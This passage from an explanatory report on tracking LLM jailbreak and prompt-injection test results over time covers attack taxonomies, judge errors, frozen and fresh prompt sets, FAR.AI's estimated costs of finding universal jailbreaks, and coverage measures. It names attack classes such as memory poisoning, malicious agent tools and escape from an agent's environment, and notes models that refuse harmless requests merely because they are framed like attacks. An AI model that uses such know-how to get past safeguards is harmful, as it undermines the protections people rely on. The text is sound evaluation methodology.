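That requirement protects old trends, but it can also preserve old labelling mistakes. Suppose labellers put an unusual attack in the nearest available leaf, and the company adds a better leaf two years later. Leaving the attack in the old leaf keeps it misclassified, but moving it changes the old success rates. A company can avoid the choice by storing both labels, then using the original label to continue the old trend and the current label to start a new one.

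MLCommons also has a faster way to admit attacks that suddenly become prominent. Its security group has to agree that the attack has had substantial coverage in the press or in incident reports, that practitioners have taken it up quickly, or that outside bodies want to test or standardise it. The group records these attacks separately from those it found through its systematic literature search. This is sensible, because publicity is a poor guide to how common a mechanism is, and a few famous jailbreaks could otherwise dominate the collection.

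### Three tiers, and tests that others can repeat

MLCommons sorts the attack mechanisms in its taxonomy into three tiers and reports benchmark results only for Tier 1, a representative subset. Tiers 2 and 3 give broader coverage for research. Maple and colleagues choose the Tier 1 mechanisms using the taxonomy and published evidence, aiming for a spread across the main families while keeping the benchmark's size under control.

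The tiers make releases easier to compare because researchers can study a new attack in the lower tiers without affecting the reported average. Promoting it to Tier 1 would change that average. If ten Tier 1 mechanisms have an average success rate of 15% and MLCommons adds an eleventh with a rate of 60%, the average rises to 19% even though no model has changed. The fairest way to handle this would be to report the average with and without the new mechanism for one release.

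Other provisions concern how testers make the prompts. MLCommons (2026) calls for deterministic transformations, which always turn the same request into the same attack, and for documented settings, to "preserve longitudinal stability". If testers change a setting between rounds, for example by misspelling 20% of the words in each request instead of 5%, the attacks change in strength even though the column keeps the same name and definition.

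Many attacks can't be deterministic, because a language model writes them. For these attacks, MLCommons wants several variants of each mechanism, managed in a controlled way. Maple and colleagues rely partly on expert judgement to choose variants for the early releases and want to move towards a formal procedure. Until they have one, two groups of experts could follow the same taxonomy and one could still choose harder variants than the other.

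Maple and colleagues also call for separate results for each mechanism, because a single total could conceal a shift in the mix. A judge that misreads one kind of answer could still create a false trend in one column. When they published the taxonomy, they had not yet measured the judge's reliability for each attack family, but they set this as a criterion for the later benchmark.

### The OWASP Top 10

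OWASP's list of the ten most serious risks for language-model applications has had three main editions. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, a reference page from a programming-education site, dates the first to 2023. OWASP (2026) published the latest in August 2026. OWASP numbers its entries by rank, so the same number has referred to different risks in different years. The table lists each entry under its current name. The 2026 order comes from SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

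| Entry | 2023/24 | 2025 | 2026 | Name or scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 | Same name |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 | Same name |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 | Same name |
| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 | Formerly "supply chain vulnerabilities" |
| Data and model poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 | Formerly "training data poisoning" |
| Unbounded consumption | 4 | 10 | 6 | Formerly "model denial of service", now wider |
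| Misinformation | 9 | 9 | 7 | Formerly "overreliance" |
| Hidden context exposure | None | 7 | 8 | Added as "system prompt leakage", now wider |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | None | 8 | 9 | Added in 2025 |
| Improper output handling | 2 | 5 | 10 | Formerly "insecure output handling" |
| Insecure plugin design | 7 | None | None | No entry of its own since 2025 |
| Model theft | 10 | None | None | No entry of its own since 2025 |

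Only prompt injection has had the same number in all three editions of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. Number 7 has meant insecure plugin design, then system prompt leakage, then misinformation, so a red-team report that files a finding under "LLM07" is ambiguous unless it also gives the year of the edition.

The 2025 edition made the larger changes, with two new entries and two that disappeared. In 2026 OWASP kept the same ten categories, moved eight of them and renamed one. System prompt leakage, which covered the developer's hidden instructions to the model, became the broader hidden context exposure, which covers anything an attacker can read back that the user was not meant to see. An old result fits inside the new category but describes only part of it. In a crosswalk, the company would mark the old class as narrower than the new one and would not draw a single trend line through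 both.

Ranks can also change for reasons unrelated to how often an attack works. Invicti reports that practitioners voted misinformation near the bottom of the 2026 list, but it ranked near the top in records of real incidents, and it ended up seventh. Prompt injection stayed first despite few incidents, which Invicti takes as a sign that defences are working. The low count is hard to interpret, though, because companies may also fail to notice or report some injections.

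Maple and colleagues consider risk lists like OWASP's too coarse to use as benchmark classes. The email company could instead label each test with the OWASP entry and its year. It could then answer a customer who asks about the OWASP list, and keep its own columns the same when OWASP changes the order.

The 2026 edition comes with mappings to several other schemes, including NIST's, MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's own list for AI agents. These mappings connect different taxonomies in the same year, so they don't replace a crosswalk from the 2025 edition to the 2026 one.

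### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE gives ATLAS entries permanent numbers that don't depend on rank, so its revisions are easier to follow than OWASP's. MITRE also makes revisions much more often. MITRE (2021) lists the contents of ATLAS as of June 2021, when its website opened, and MITRE's *Updates* (2025) does the same for October 2025. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a vendor's guide, takes the November figures from MITRE's changelog. The last row repeats Expel's count.

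| Date | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | What MITRE added or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | Imported 14 of the tactics from ATT&CK |
| October 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | Maturity labels, and techniques for altering an agent's memory, conversation or configuration |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | A tactic called Lateral Movement, for attackers who spread from one system to another |
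| August 2026 | 16 | 101 | 77 | More attacks on agents, through monthly releases |

The number of tactics was the same in 2021 and 2026, but the lists differ. Four of the current sixteen have creation dates between October 2023 and October 2025. Ten more are dated January 2022, but many of these have counterparts in ATT&CK, the source of most of the 2021 tactics. MITRE probably gave the imported tactics their own ATLAS numbers that month. A creation date therefore shows when an entry began, not when attackers began using the tactic.

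Much of the growth since 2025 concerns agents, which are models that can act through tools. Zenity, a company that sells security for agents, worked with MITRE on the first 14 techniques and sub-techniques of this kind. *MITRE ATLAS*, an independent guide, lists two more from February 2026: Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool, where an attacker offers a malicious tool for others to install, and Escape to Host, where an attacker uses an agent's tools to break out of the agent's sealed environment. The guide states that its version details come mostly from Vectra AI, not from MITRE's changelog.

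*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a phase of work ending in April 2026 helped develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and announces that ATLAS is moving to monthly releases. Monthly releases help defenders who want prompt warning of new attacks, but they make ATLAS a poor source of columns unless a team freezes one version.

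A coverage percentage can fall as the list of techniques grows, even if the product and the tests stay the same. If a company had tested 33 of the 66 techniques in October 2025, it could report 50% coverage, but by August 2026 the same 33 would be only 33% of the list. The company could choose one ATLAS version for each test round and keep a list of later additions to consider for the next. MITRE also keeps a copy of ATT&CK Sync, a tool that helps organisations adopt new versions of ATT&CK, among its ATLAS software.

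By July 2026 MITRE had also added a field to each technique that lists the kinds of AI it applies to, such as predictive, generative or agentic. A company with no agents can filter out techniques that apply only to agents. OWASP instead published a separate list for agents in December 2025, with its own numbering. MITRE's field is more convenient for a coverage matrix, because an attack that works on both chatbots and agents needs only one entry.

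### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) revises its taxonomy, AI 100-2, in whole editions, and published one in January 2024 and another in March 2025. The 2025 edition renamed direct prompt injection "direct prompting attacks", kept the name of indirect prompt injection, and added a section on the security of agents. A company that used NIST's 2024 names for the two columns in the worked example would have had to rename one in 2025 to match, even if every test in it stayed the same.

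In November 2026 NIST released a draft of the next edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), and moved it to a new series as Special Publication 2400-102. NIST says the draft builds on the "historical" AI 100-2 series. The draft keeps the same title, and its taxonomy still sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of a system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge.

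However, the abstract refers to the security of "SI systems", without expanding the abbreviation, where the 2025 edition used "AI systems". Neither this change nor the new series number is a reason to reclassify an old test result. The company would need to compare each definition across the two editions before deciding whether any class had changed.

NIST is accepting comments on the draft until 18 December, so the definitions in it may still change. Until NIST publishes a final version, the company could prepare a provisional crosswalk and keep reporting under the 2025 edition.

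### When a new capability needs a new column

When a product gains tools, memory or the ability to read images, attackers can often use an old manipulation in a new place. The new place deserves its own column mainly if attacks there need a different fix, which the company can check with an experiment.

Suppose an order disguised as a system message works in 20% of attempts, whether it arrives in an email or in a tool's output. If training the model to ignore such orders cuts both rates to 4%, the tool attack is a variant of the old class and needs only a label for the delivery channel. But if the rate falls to 4% for emails and only to 18% for tool outputs, the tool attack probably needs its own fix and its own column.

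Tools also allow attacks that have little to do with wording. If an attacker publishes a malicious tool and a company installs it, the model may use the tool exactly as its description says. Checking tools before installing them might help, but teaching the model to resist fake system messages won't, so this attack deserves a new column. Escape to Host also needs its own column, or a place in a separate table for ordinary software flaws, because the weakness is partly in the environment around the model.

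When an assistant has memory, the same injected instruction can belong to either an old class or a new one. If an instruction hidden in an email changes only the summary the assistant is writing, it is ordinary indirect injection. If the assistant saves the instruction, it can influence conversations weeks later, after the email is gone. Testing this takes at least two sessions, one to plant the instruction and one to see whether it works. It also requires different fixes, such as controlling what the assistant may save and letting users inspect it.

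ATLAS puts poisoned memory and poisoned conversation threads in one technique, AI Agent Context Poisoning, with a sub-technique for each. A company with a small testing budget could likewise use one column for poisoned context and label the two kinds separately, so that it could split the column later without rereading every transcript.

A photograph of a written instruction is close to an ordinary text attack. If the product extracts the words and sends them through its text filter, the old fix may be enough. An attacker can also change an image's pixels in ways that affect the model but contain no readable text. A text filter can't catch this, so the attack needs a different defence and its own column. The same distinction applies to sound, between a spoken instruction and noise that only the model responds to.

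Maple and colleagues describe an attack that might justify a new branch in their taxonomy. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and an attacker might exploit that limit to displace earlier instructions. The wording could be entirely innocent, so none of the existing branches would describe the attack well.

A new column has no results for earlier models. If the company can still run its old model, it should run the new tests on that model too, so that the column starts with two results to compare. If the old model is no longer available, its cell should stay marked "untested".

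## Comparing successive models within one attack class

Two success rates in the same column may not be comparable, even if the column's name, definition and mix of tests stayed the same through a model update. Suppose the email company reports a 12% success rate for fictional framing on its old model and 18% on the new one. Its testers tried each request once on the old model, but ten times on the new one, counting a success if any try worked. Under that rule, a success rate of only 2% per try would produce a reported rate of about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). The reported rate could therefore rise even though a single try is one-sixth as likely to succeed on the new model.

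Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a harm rate depends on the model and on how testers try to elicit the harm, what they count as harm, what kind of attacker they assume and how they sample. Changing any of these testing choices can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

### What two success rates have to share

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, say that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that make sense to compare and the tests measure those quantities accurately. They draw a parallel with medicine, where no one would compare three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another, even in a very large study.

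A published comparison of two jailbreaks on a Llama 2 model mistakenly compared success rates measured with different numbers of tries. Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 89%, and Greedy Coordinate Gradient had 31%. But Generation Exploitation sampled 392 responses to each request and kept the most promising one, while Greedy Coordinate Gradient got a single response at the end of its search. A request that works 1% of the time will work at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

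Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much of the advantage came from the extra tries. The success rate for single responses stayed near 20% under almost all of their sampling settings, but the rate for the best of 49 responses rose as they made the output more random. When they sent each plain request to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times, without a jailbreak, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study had reported 88% for its best jailbreak on that model, although with a different judge. So if the email company allows ten tries in its attack columns, it should also allow ten in the column for plain requests.

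The attempt budget is only one of the conditions that have to match.

| Condition | How a change can mislead | What to report with the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt budget | More tries per request raise the rate | Tries per request, and whether one success is enough |
| Attacker strength | A better attacker finds weaknesses that the old one missed | The attacker's version, its query limit and whether it sees the target's replies |
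| Harmful requests | Models answer mild requests more often, with or without an attack | The set of requests, and the results without an attack |
| Judge | A stricter or laxer judge changes the count | The judge's version, and its error rates on each model |
| Success criterion | Counting partial help raises the rate | The written rule and any score threshold |
| System prompt and settings | New instructions or more reasoning time can change how often the model refuses | The prompt's version, reasoning level, randomness and length limit |
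| External filters | A new filter lowers the rate even if the model is the same | Which filters were active, with results for the model alone if possible |

Some test sets contain requests that are barely harmful, which can distort comparisons between models. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that an earlier study had presented as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities. They judged that answering would clearly break the policy in one case, be borderline in seven, and be clearly acceptable in two. A new model that correctly answered the acceptable requests would look less safe than an old model that refused them.

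Attacker strength is harder to hold fixed, because real attackers improve. An attacking program from 2025 gives comparable results each year, but those results become less relevant to current attacks. The company can keep the old attacker for the trend and run a newer one on both models. A stronger attacker isn't always more informative, though. Kaur gives the example of an attack that succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 85% against a safe one. Five failures of that attack are weaker evidence of safety than one failure of an attack with rates of 90% and 10%.

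Whether to compare models with or without their filters depends on who will use the result. A customer wants to know how often the whole product fails, so a new filter that stops attacks is an improvement. A developer who plans to use the same model in another product needs the model's failure rate without the filter.

Sometimes a condition has to change, for example when a provider withdraws the judge or the company rewrites its system prompt. As with a new column, the company should also run the old model under the new conditions, so that one pair of results differs only in the model. If the old model is no longer available, the company should start a new series. Repairing the old series later is often impossible because, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, it requires very detailed logs of the original experiment.

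### Frozen and fresh sets

Even when all these conditions match, the company has to choose between old prompts and new ones. A frozen set uses the same prompts for every model. A fresh set contains new variants of the same attack class, which testers generate for each round by a fixed procedure. The company tests fictional framing both ways, with 500 attempts each time. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, assuming independent attempts.

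| Set | Old model | New model | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 60 of 500, or 12% (9.4% to 15.1%) | 10 of 500, or 2% (1.1% to 3.6%) | 10 (7 to 13) |
| Fresh | 65 of 500, or 13% (10.3% to 16.2%) | 45 of 500, or 9% (6.8% to 11.8%) | 4 (0.1 to 7.9) |

On fresh stories, the new model stopped less than a third of the attacks that would have worked on the previous model. If the company had run only the frozen set, it could have announced that successful attacks had fallen by five-sixths.

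The two sets were about equally hard for the old model, at 12% and 13%, so the frozen prompts do not seem to have been unusual at the start. But against the new model, they are much weaker than fresh ones. The simplest explanation is that about 4 points of the 10-point fall reflect better resistance to fictional framing, and the other 6 apply only to those particular prompts. The developer may have trained on them, or a filter may recognise their wording. Testers can cause this by reporting the prompts to the developer, although reporting them is otherwise good practice.

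The 6-point difference has a confidence interval of about 1 to 11 points. The data are good evidence that some of the improvement is specific to the known prompts, but "most of it" is only the best estimate.

Fresh sets also have a weakness, because the old and new models are tested on different prompts. If the generator wrote weaker stories in the second round, the success rate would fall even if the new model were no more resistant. The company can check this by running the second set on the old model. A result near 13%, the old model's rate on the first set, would mean the two sets were similarly hard.

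Repeated prompts can also make the intervals too narrow. Suppose each fresh set consists of 50 stories, with ten attempts per story. Attempts with the same story tend to succeed or fail together, and a correlation of 0.3 between them would make the interval nearly twice as wide. The change on fresh stories could then be anything from a fall of about 11 points to a rise of about 3. Using 500 different stories, with one attempt each, would give a much more precise estimate from the same number of attempts.

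Freezing only the prompts that succeeded can make a later model look more resistant than it is. Suppose testers try 100 stories once each, every story has a 30% chance of working, and they save the 30 or so that succeed. If they ran those 30 again on the same model, only about nine would work, so the success rate would fall from 100% to 30% with no change in the model. The company should therefore include the failures in the frozen set, or rerun the whole set on the old model to get a starting rate.

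Some evidence suggests that guardrails, the separate models that filter a chatbot's inputs and outputs, overfit to known prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared guardrails' accuracy on 1,300 prompts from public datasets with their accuracy on 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy overall but scored 57.2 percentage points lower on the new prompts. The public prompts were openly harmful while the new ones hid the harm in context, so the gap reflects both how unfamiliar the new prompts were and how much harder they were. In the email company's case, the old model's similar rates on both sets help separate these two effects.

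*Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), from researchers at Microsoft and Johns Hopkins University, describes a way to renew a test set while still giving every model the same prompts. The method runs existing attacks against a few development models, collects the resulting prompts and selects an effective subset as the benchmark. The selected prompts also worked on 13 models not used in the selection, including newer ones. A team can repeat the process when the prompts become too familiar. It should exclude the development models from its comparisons, because the selection favoured prompts that worked on them.

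### When the judge changes

If the judge makes mistakes, the rate it reports differs from the true one. Chouldechova and colleagues express the expected rate as

reported rate = *t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*),

where *a* is the true success rate, *t* is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and *f* is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes.

Suppose the true attack success rate is 9% for both the old and the new model. The old judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures, so the reported rate is 12.7%. The company then switches to a judge that catches 75% of successes and wrongly flags 1% of failures, and the reported rate drops to 7.7%. The 5-point drop comes entirely from the change of judge. Most of it is due to fewer false alarms, because 91% of attempts fail and each failure can be wrongly flagged.

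When the judge changes, the company can have the new one score its old transcripts, as with a change of labeller. A change in the judge's errors is harder to notice when the judge stays the same but a new model writes differently. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems, each with a true success rate of 50%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other because it makes different kinds of mistakes. Beyond overall accuracy, the company therefore needs to know how often the judge misses successes and how often it counts failed attacks as successes, separately for each model.

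*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that these errors can be very large. It used 6,642 human labels to check four judges on responses from four open-weight models under five attack methods. On average, the judges were only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. But people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals. A judge that does badly on the harder cases that remained may still do fairly well on a full set of 500 attempts.

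The study also found that a judge's false alarms inflate measured success most for attacks with many tries. If a judge wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless responses, an attack with a thousand tries has a 63% chance of at least one false success.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends multiplying the success rate by the share of flagged responses that people confirm as harmful. This corrects for false alarms but ignores successes that the judge missed. If people confirmed 36 of the email company's 45 fresh-set successes, the corrected rate would be 7.2%. But if they also read 100 of the other 455 responses and found two missed successes, there would probably be about nine among the 455, bringing the total back to 45. Checking a sample of the failures takes more work, but without it the correction can only lower the rate.

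### The MLCommons resilience gap

MLCommons uses what it calls a paired protocol to compare each model's responses with and without an attack. The tester sends a harmful request without an attack and records whether the response breaks the safety rules. The tester then applies each attack to the same request, and the same judge scores the new responses. The resilience gap is the share of safe responses without an attack minus the share under attack.

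*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) used this protocol in version 0.5 of the benchmark, with 1,200 requests from twelve hazard categories, and describes the results as a matrix of hazards by attack types. Across 39 open-weight text models, the share of safe responses fell from 79.89% to 60.07% under attack. Every model scored worse, and 35 received a lower grade.

Pairing removes one major source of error, since a hard or easy set of requests affects both halves of the test. But the gap alone can't show whether a new model is safer than an old one. If the old model gives 95% safe responses without an attack and 85% with one, its gap is 10 points. If the new model gives 85% and 80%, its gap is only 5 points, although it is less safe in both conditions. Goel and colleagues report both scores as well as the gap, and a company tracking a trend should do the same.

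The grades are less useful for tracking a trend, because Goel and colleagues set most of them relative to a reference model. A model with the same unsafe rate as the reference gets "Good". If a later release used a reference model with half that rate, the same result would get "Fair".

Goel and colleagues tested five candidate judges on 921 responses and chose the one with the best balance of errors. It still missed 17.1% of violations and wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe responses. Another candidate wrongly flagged almost no safe responses but missed 84.8% of violations. They considered the chosen judge too inaccurate for a version 1.0 benchmark but stable enough for a draft.

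These error rates do not fit the baseline results. If the judge had wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe responses to plain requests, it would have reported at least 29.7% of all responses to those requests as unsafe, but it reported only 20.1%. Its false-alarm rate was probably lower on plain requests than on the 921 test responses, which involved attacks. Correcting the 39.9% unsafe rate under attack for the measured errors gives a true rate of roughly 19%. This estimate comes from a small sample, but it suggests that a good part of the 20-point gap could come from extra false alarms under attack.

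The October 2026 release, version 1.0, had an average gap of 7.57 points. This is not evidence that models became harder to jailbreak, because Maple and colleagues tested eight models instead of 39 and used different requests, attacks and judges. The gap also differed greatly by model size. The three models with 31 billion parameters or fewer had a mean gap of about 21 points, so if each model counts equally, the five larger ones must have averaged close to zero.

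The larger models' average is low partly because three of them gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. Besides refusals triggered by the form of the jailbreak, Maple and colleagues list genuine robustness, judge errors and failure to understand the altered request as possible reasons. A developer can check for refusals based on form by putting harmless requests inside the same attacks. If the model refuses those too, it has learned to avoid the format, which should not be counted as better judgement about harm.

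Maple and colleagues had human labels to calibrate their judges, but the judges still tended to flag safe responses. The researchers also excluded one of their twelve attacks from the results because the judges could not score it properly, so including it in version 1.1 would change the average.

### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

In summer 2026, FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, with test results in *AI Security Leaderboard*. Under the standard, developers should protect their models against common jailbreaks used for cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. FAR.AI treats the standard as a minimum, so a model that meets it may still be insecure.

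The standard uses 67 techniques: 23 core strategies that carry the harmful request, 21 additions such as a persona or false authority, 17 transformations such as encodings, and 6 follow-up messages. All are static, meaning the attack never adapts to the target's replies. This keeps the test repeatable and inexpensive to run, but Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks show how much a static test can miss.

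FAR.AI combined the techniques into 1,000 random variants and 500 that an experienced red-teamer designed. It tested them on 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five areas (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats). It first tried each variant on eight goals per area. If a variant succeeded on at least half of the eight in an area, FAR.AI tried it on 24 others in that area, and if it again succeeded on at least half, on all 72. FAR.AI calls a variant a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on at least 75% of an area's 72 goals.

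| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert variants | Average spending per random jailbreak found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The difference between the random and expert variants also shows how much attacker strength matters. The share of variants that worked on Grok 4.5 rose from 6% to 77% when a person chose the combinations, even though the techniques, goals and judge were the same.

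FAR.AI's main measure of security is the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Dividing total spending by the number found is a poor guide to what an attacker would pay, since an attacker needs only one and many of those found are close copies. FAR.AI therefore also estimates the cost for an attacker who tries variants in random order and stops at the first that works. The estimate multiplies four quantities:

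- the average price of one attempt
- the average number of attempts needed to test a variant
- the number of variants the attacker has to go through
- a correction for variants that are nearly the same.

The attacker tests each variant on 8 goals and continues to a total of 103 attempts only if the variant looks promising. If one variant in ten looks promising, this takes an average of 17.5 attempts per variant, compared with 103 without the initial test.

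On this estimate, a universal jailbreak costs $102–$206 for Grok 4.5 and $307–$581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the area. These ranges exclude biology, where neither model had a universal jailbreak. Without the quick test, they rise to $719–$954 for Grok 4.5 and $1,900–$6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models ranked in the same order under every setting FAR.AI tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

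Readers also need to check which cost a source gives. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for cyberattacks with Grok 4.5, while the report estimates $206 for an attacker who stops at the first success. The announcement also says $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every area, but the report found no universal jailbreak for biology on that model.

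### Successive versions of Grok, Claude and GPT

Developers often release a new model with a system card, a document that reports safety results. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* criticizes developers for describing their safeguards in their own terms and usually comparing a model only with its predecessor. That comparison would still help track one attack class over time if the developer tested both models under the same conditions. FAR.AI, an outside organization, tested three such pairs, running Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 in the week of 29 June 2026 and their successors in the week of 13 July.

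FAR.AI's results show no trend between successive Anthropic or OpenAI models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5, and none on GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The test was too easy for both models in each pair, so the newer one may be more secure, less secure or the same. FAR.AI's estimate that a jailbreak would cost more than $14,200 doesn't distinguish them either, because FAR.AI gives the same minimum for every model and area where it found no universal jailbreak.

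The conditions also differed slightly. FAR.AI ran the first stage at a medium reasoning level for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but at higher levels for their predecessors. FAR.AI says that more reasoning generally makes models harder to jailbreak, so the newer models probably faced a slightly harder test, which they still passed. It also raised the response limit from 8,192 to 128,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). Fewer than 0.1% of responses seem to have hit the lower limit, so this probably had little effect.

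The two versions of Grok differ more. Among the expert variants, the number of universal jailbreaks for biology fell from ten on Grok 4.3 to none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas Grok 4.5 had a similar number or more. Among the random variants, Grok 4.5 had more universal jailbreaks overall. If FAR.AI had published only the biology result, xAI's safeguards would have appeared to improve.

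Even the improvement in biology is uncertain, because the judge misses many successful attacks. FAR.AI scored responses with GPT-5.4-mini and compared 600 of its verdicts with human labels. The judge wrongly flagged only 2.3% of failed attacks, but it missed 23.6% of successful ones and 33% of those in biology. If it missed a third of successes for every variant, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biological goals would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. Ten variants passed on Grok 4.3, so the misses must be uneven. The 600 responses included some from Grok 4.3 but none from Grok 4.5. The fall from ten passing variants to zero on Grok 4.5 could therefore reflect better safeguards or a writing style that leads the judge to miss more successes.

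These comparisons group results by type of harm and combine all 67 techniques, so they can't show whether, for example, Grok 4.5 became better at resisting role-play or worse at resisting encoded text. FAR.AI calculates how much each technique raises the success rate, so it could also publish the results for both versions of a model by attack class.

FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks and defences change. To keep later editions comparable, it would need to run Version 1.0 alongside its replacement on new models for at least one round. That means keeping the same techniques, goals, selection rules, thresholds and judge, and giving both models in a pair the same reasoning level and length limit. If OpenAI withdraws the judge model, GPT-5.4-mini, FAR.AI would have to rescore saved responses with the new judge. It should also report the number of attempts, not just the dollar cost,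 because halving the price of a model would halve the estimated cost of breaking it without weakening any safeguard.

FAR.AI could run the original 1,000 random variants on each new model as a frozen set, and also draw a fresh 1,000 by the same rules, since the 67 techniques allow more than 100 million combinations. The expert variants are harder to renew because they depend on one person's experience. A different red-teamer might choose better or worse combinations, so FAR.AI would need to run the new expert's variants on an old model before using them to judge a new one.

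## What counts as covered

If the email company tells a customer that it has tested "80% of known attacks", the customer needs to ask what the company counted. Data from one published audit of public benchmarks can be used to calculate their coverage as about 4%, 25% or 81%. All three figures come from nearly the same tests, but they differ in the unit counted and in how much testing a unit needs before it counts as covered.

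### Cells, leaves, depth and combinations

Cell coverage is the share of a matrix's cells in which testers have run at least one test. The invented matrix for the email assistant has tests in nine of its twelve cells, so its cell coverage is 75%.

Leaf coverage is the share of a taxonomy's lowest-level categories, or leaves, that testers have tried. Suppose the encoded-text column contains three leaves (base64, Morse code and invisible characters) and the company has tested only base64. The column counts as tested, but its leaf coverage is one third.

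Test depth is how hard the testers tried within a cell or leaf. It includes the number of attempts, the number of variants and the strength of the attacker. Combination coverage is the share of possible combinations of factors, such as mechanism, delivery channel and language, that testers have tried.

Researchers also disagree about whether a failed attack counts. Iyer and colleagues count a cell as covered if a benchmark contains an attack that belongs there, whatever the result. Damianakis and Psounis, evaluating their AutoPI program, count a technique as covered only if it succeeds at least once. By that measure, AutoPI covered more than 90% of their techniques against the model Qwen3.6-35B, and no rival program covered more than 65%. High coverage in this sense shows that the attacker is effective and the model is vulnerable. A model that resisted every attack would give a coverage of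 0%, however thorough the testing.

A coverage matrix has to record both whether an attack was tried and whether it succeeded. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a red-teaming program, built mostly at Google, whose map of an agent's weaknesses labels attacks as confirmed, partial, failed or untested.

Leaving out an attack class can only make a model look stronger, because an attacker needs just one class that works. Damianakis and Psounis define *R*(*c*) as the share of scenarios in which a model withstands the best available attacker limited to class *c*. The model's true strength is the lowest *R*(*c*) over all classes, so the lowest value over the tested classes can't be below the true strength. If a model withstands 90%, 80% and 36% of scenarios in three classes, testers who skip the third will report 80% instead of 36%.

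Testing a class too shallowly can cause the same error even when no class is missing. In one test that Damianakis and Psounis cite, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, with 150 attempts at each. When the testers limited the attacker to turn injection, a form of structural spoofing, the model held out in only 36% of scenarios. The unrestricted attacker seems not to have explored that technique thoroughly enough.

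### The audit of public benchmarks

Iyer and colleagues used their matrix of four targets and six techniques to find out which attacks public benchmarks test. They chose three large benchmarks for the main audit. HarmBench applies 18 attack methods to 510 kinds of harmful behaviour, InjecAgent has 1,054 cases of indirect prompt injection, and AgentDojo has 629 test cases in simulated environments where an agent uses tools.

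A benchmark received full credit for a cell if it had at least five methods there or a dedicated set of tests, and partial credit if it had one to four methods that were not its focus. The numbers in the table count leaves, and the names are the benchmarks that test each cell.

| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
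| Harmful output | 78, HarmBench (partial) | 108, HarmBench | 125, HarmBench | 53, HarmBench (partial) | 0 | 13 |
| Hijacking | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45, InjecAgent and AgentDojo | 0 |
| Exfiltration | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0, InjecAgent and AgentDojo | 13 |
| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The three benchmarks cover six of the 24 cells, or 25%. Excluding the two partly covered cells, they cover four, or 17%. None tests anything in the service-disruption row or the model-internals column, which together contain nine of the 18 untested cells.

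InjecAgent and AgentDojo test the same two cells, and HarmBench shares no cells with either. Iyer and colleagues say instead that the three benchmarks share no cells.

They then added AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, and the total stayed at six. This was a weak check because all three are jailbreak benchmarks that test for harmful output elicited by obfuscation or persuasion, which HarmBench already tests. Another benchmark for agents would have been more likely to fill a new cell.

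### Why the same tests give 25% and 81%

The leaf-weighted figure adds up the leaves in the six tested cells:

78 + 108 + 125 + 53 + 45 + 0 = 409.

Dividing by all 507 leaves gives 81%, which Iyer and colleagues round to about 80%.

The two measures diverge because the cells differ in size. The four HarmBench cells contain 364 leaves, or 72% of the taxonomy, while the 18 untested cells contain only 98. Cell coverage weights every cell equally, while leaf-weighted coverage gives most of the weight to the jailbreaks that researchers have studied most.

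| What counts | Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Cells with any test | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| Cells with full credit | 4 of 24 | 17% |
| Leaves in cells with any test | 409 of 507 | 81% |
| Leaves in cells with full credit | 278 of 507 | 55% |
| Leaves that HarmBench's own methods could match | At most 18 of 507 | At most 4% |

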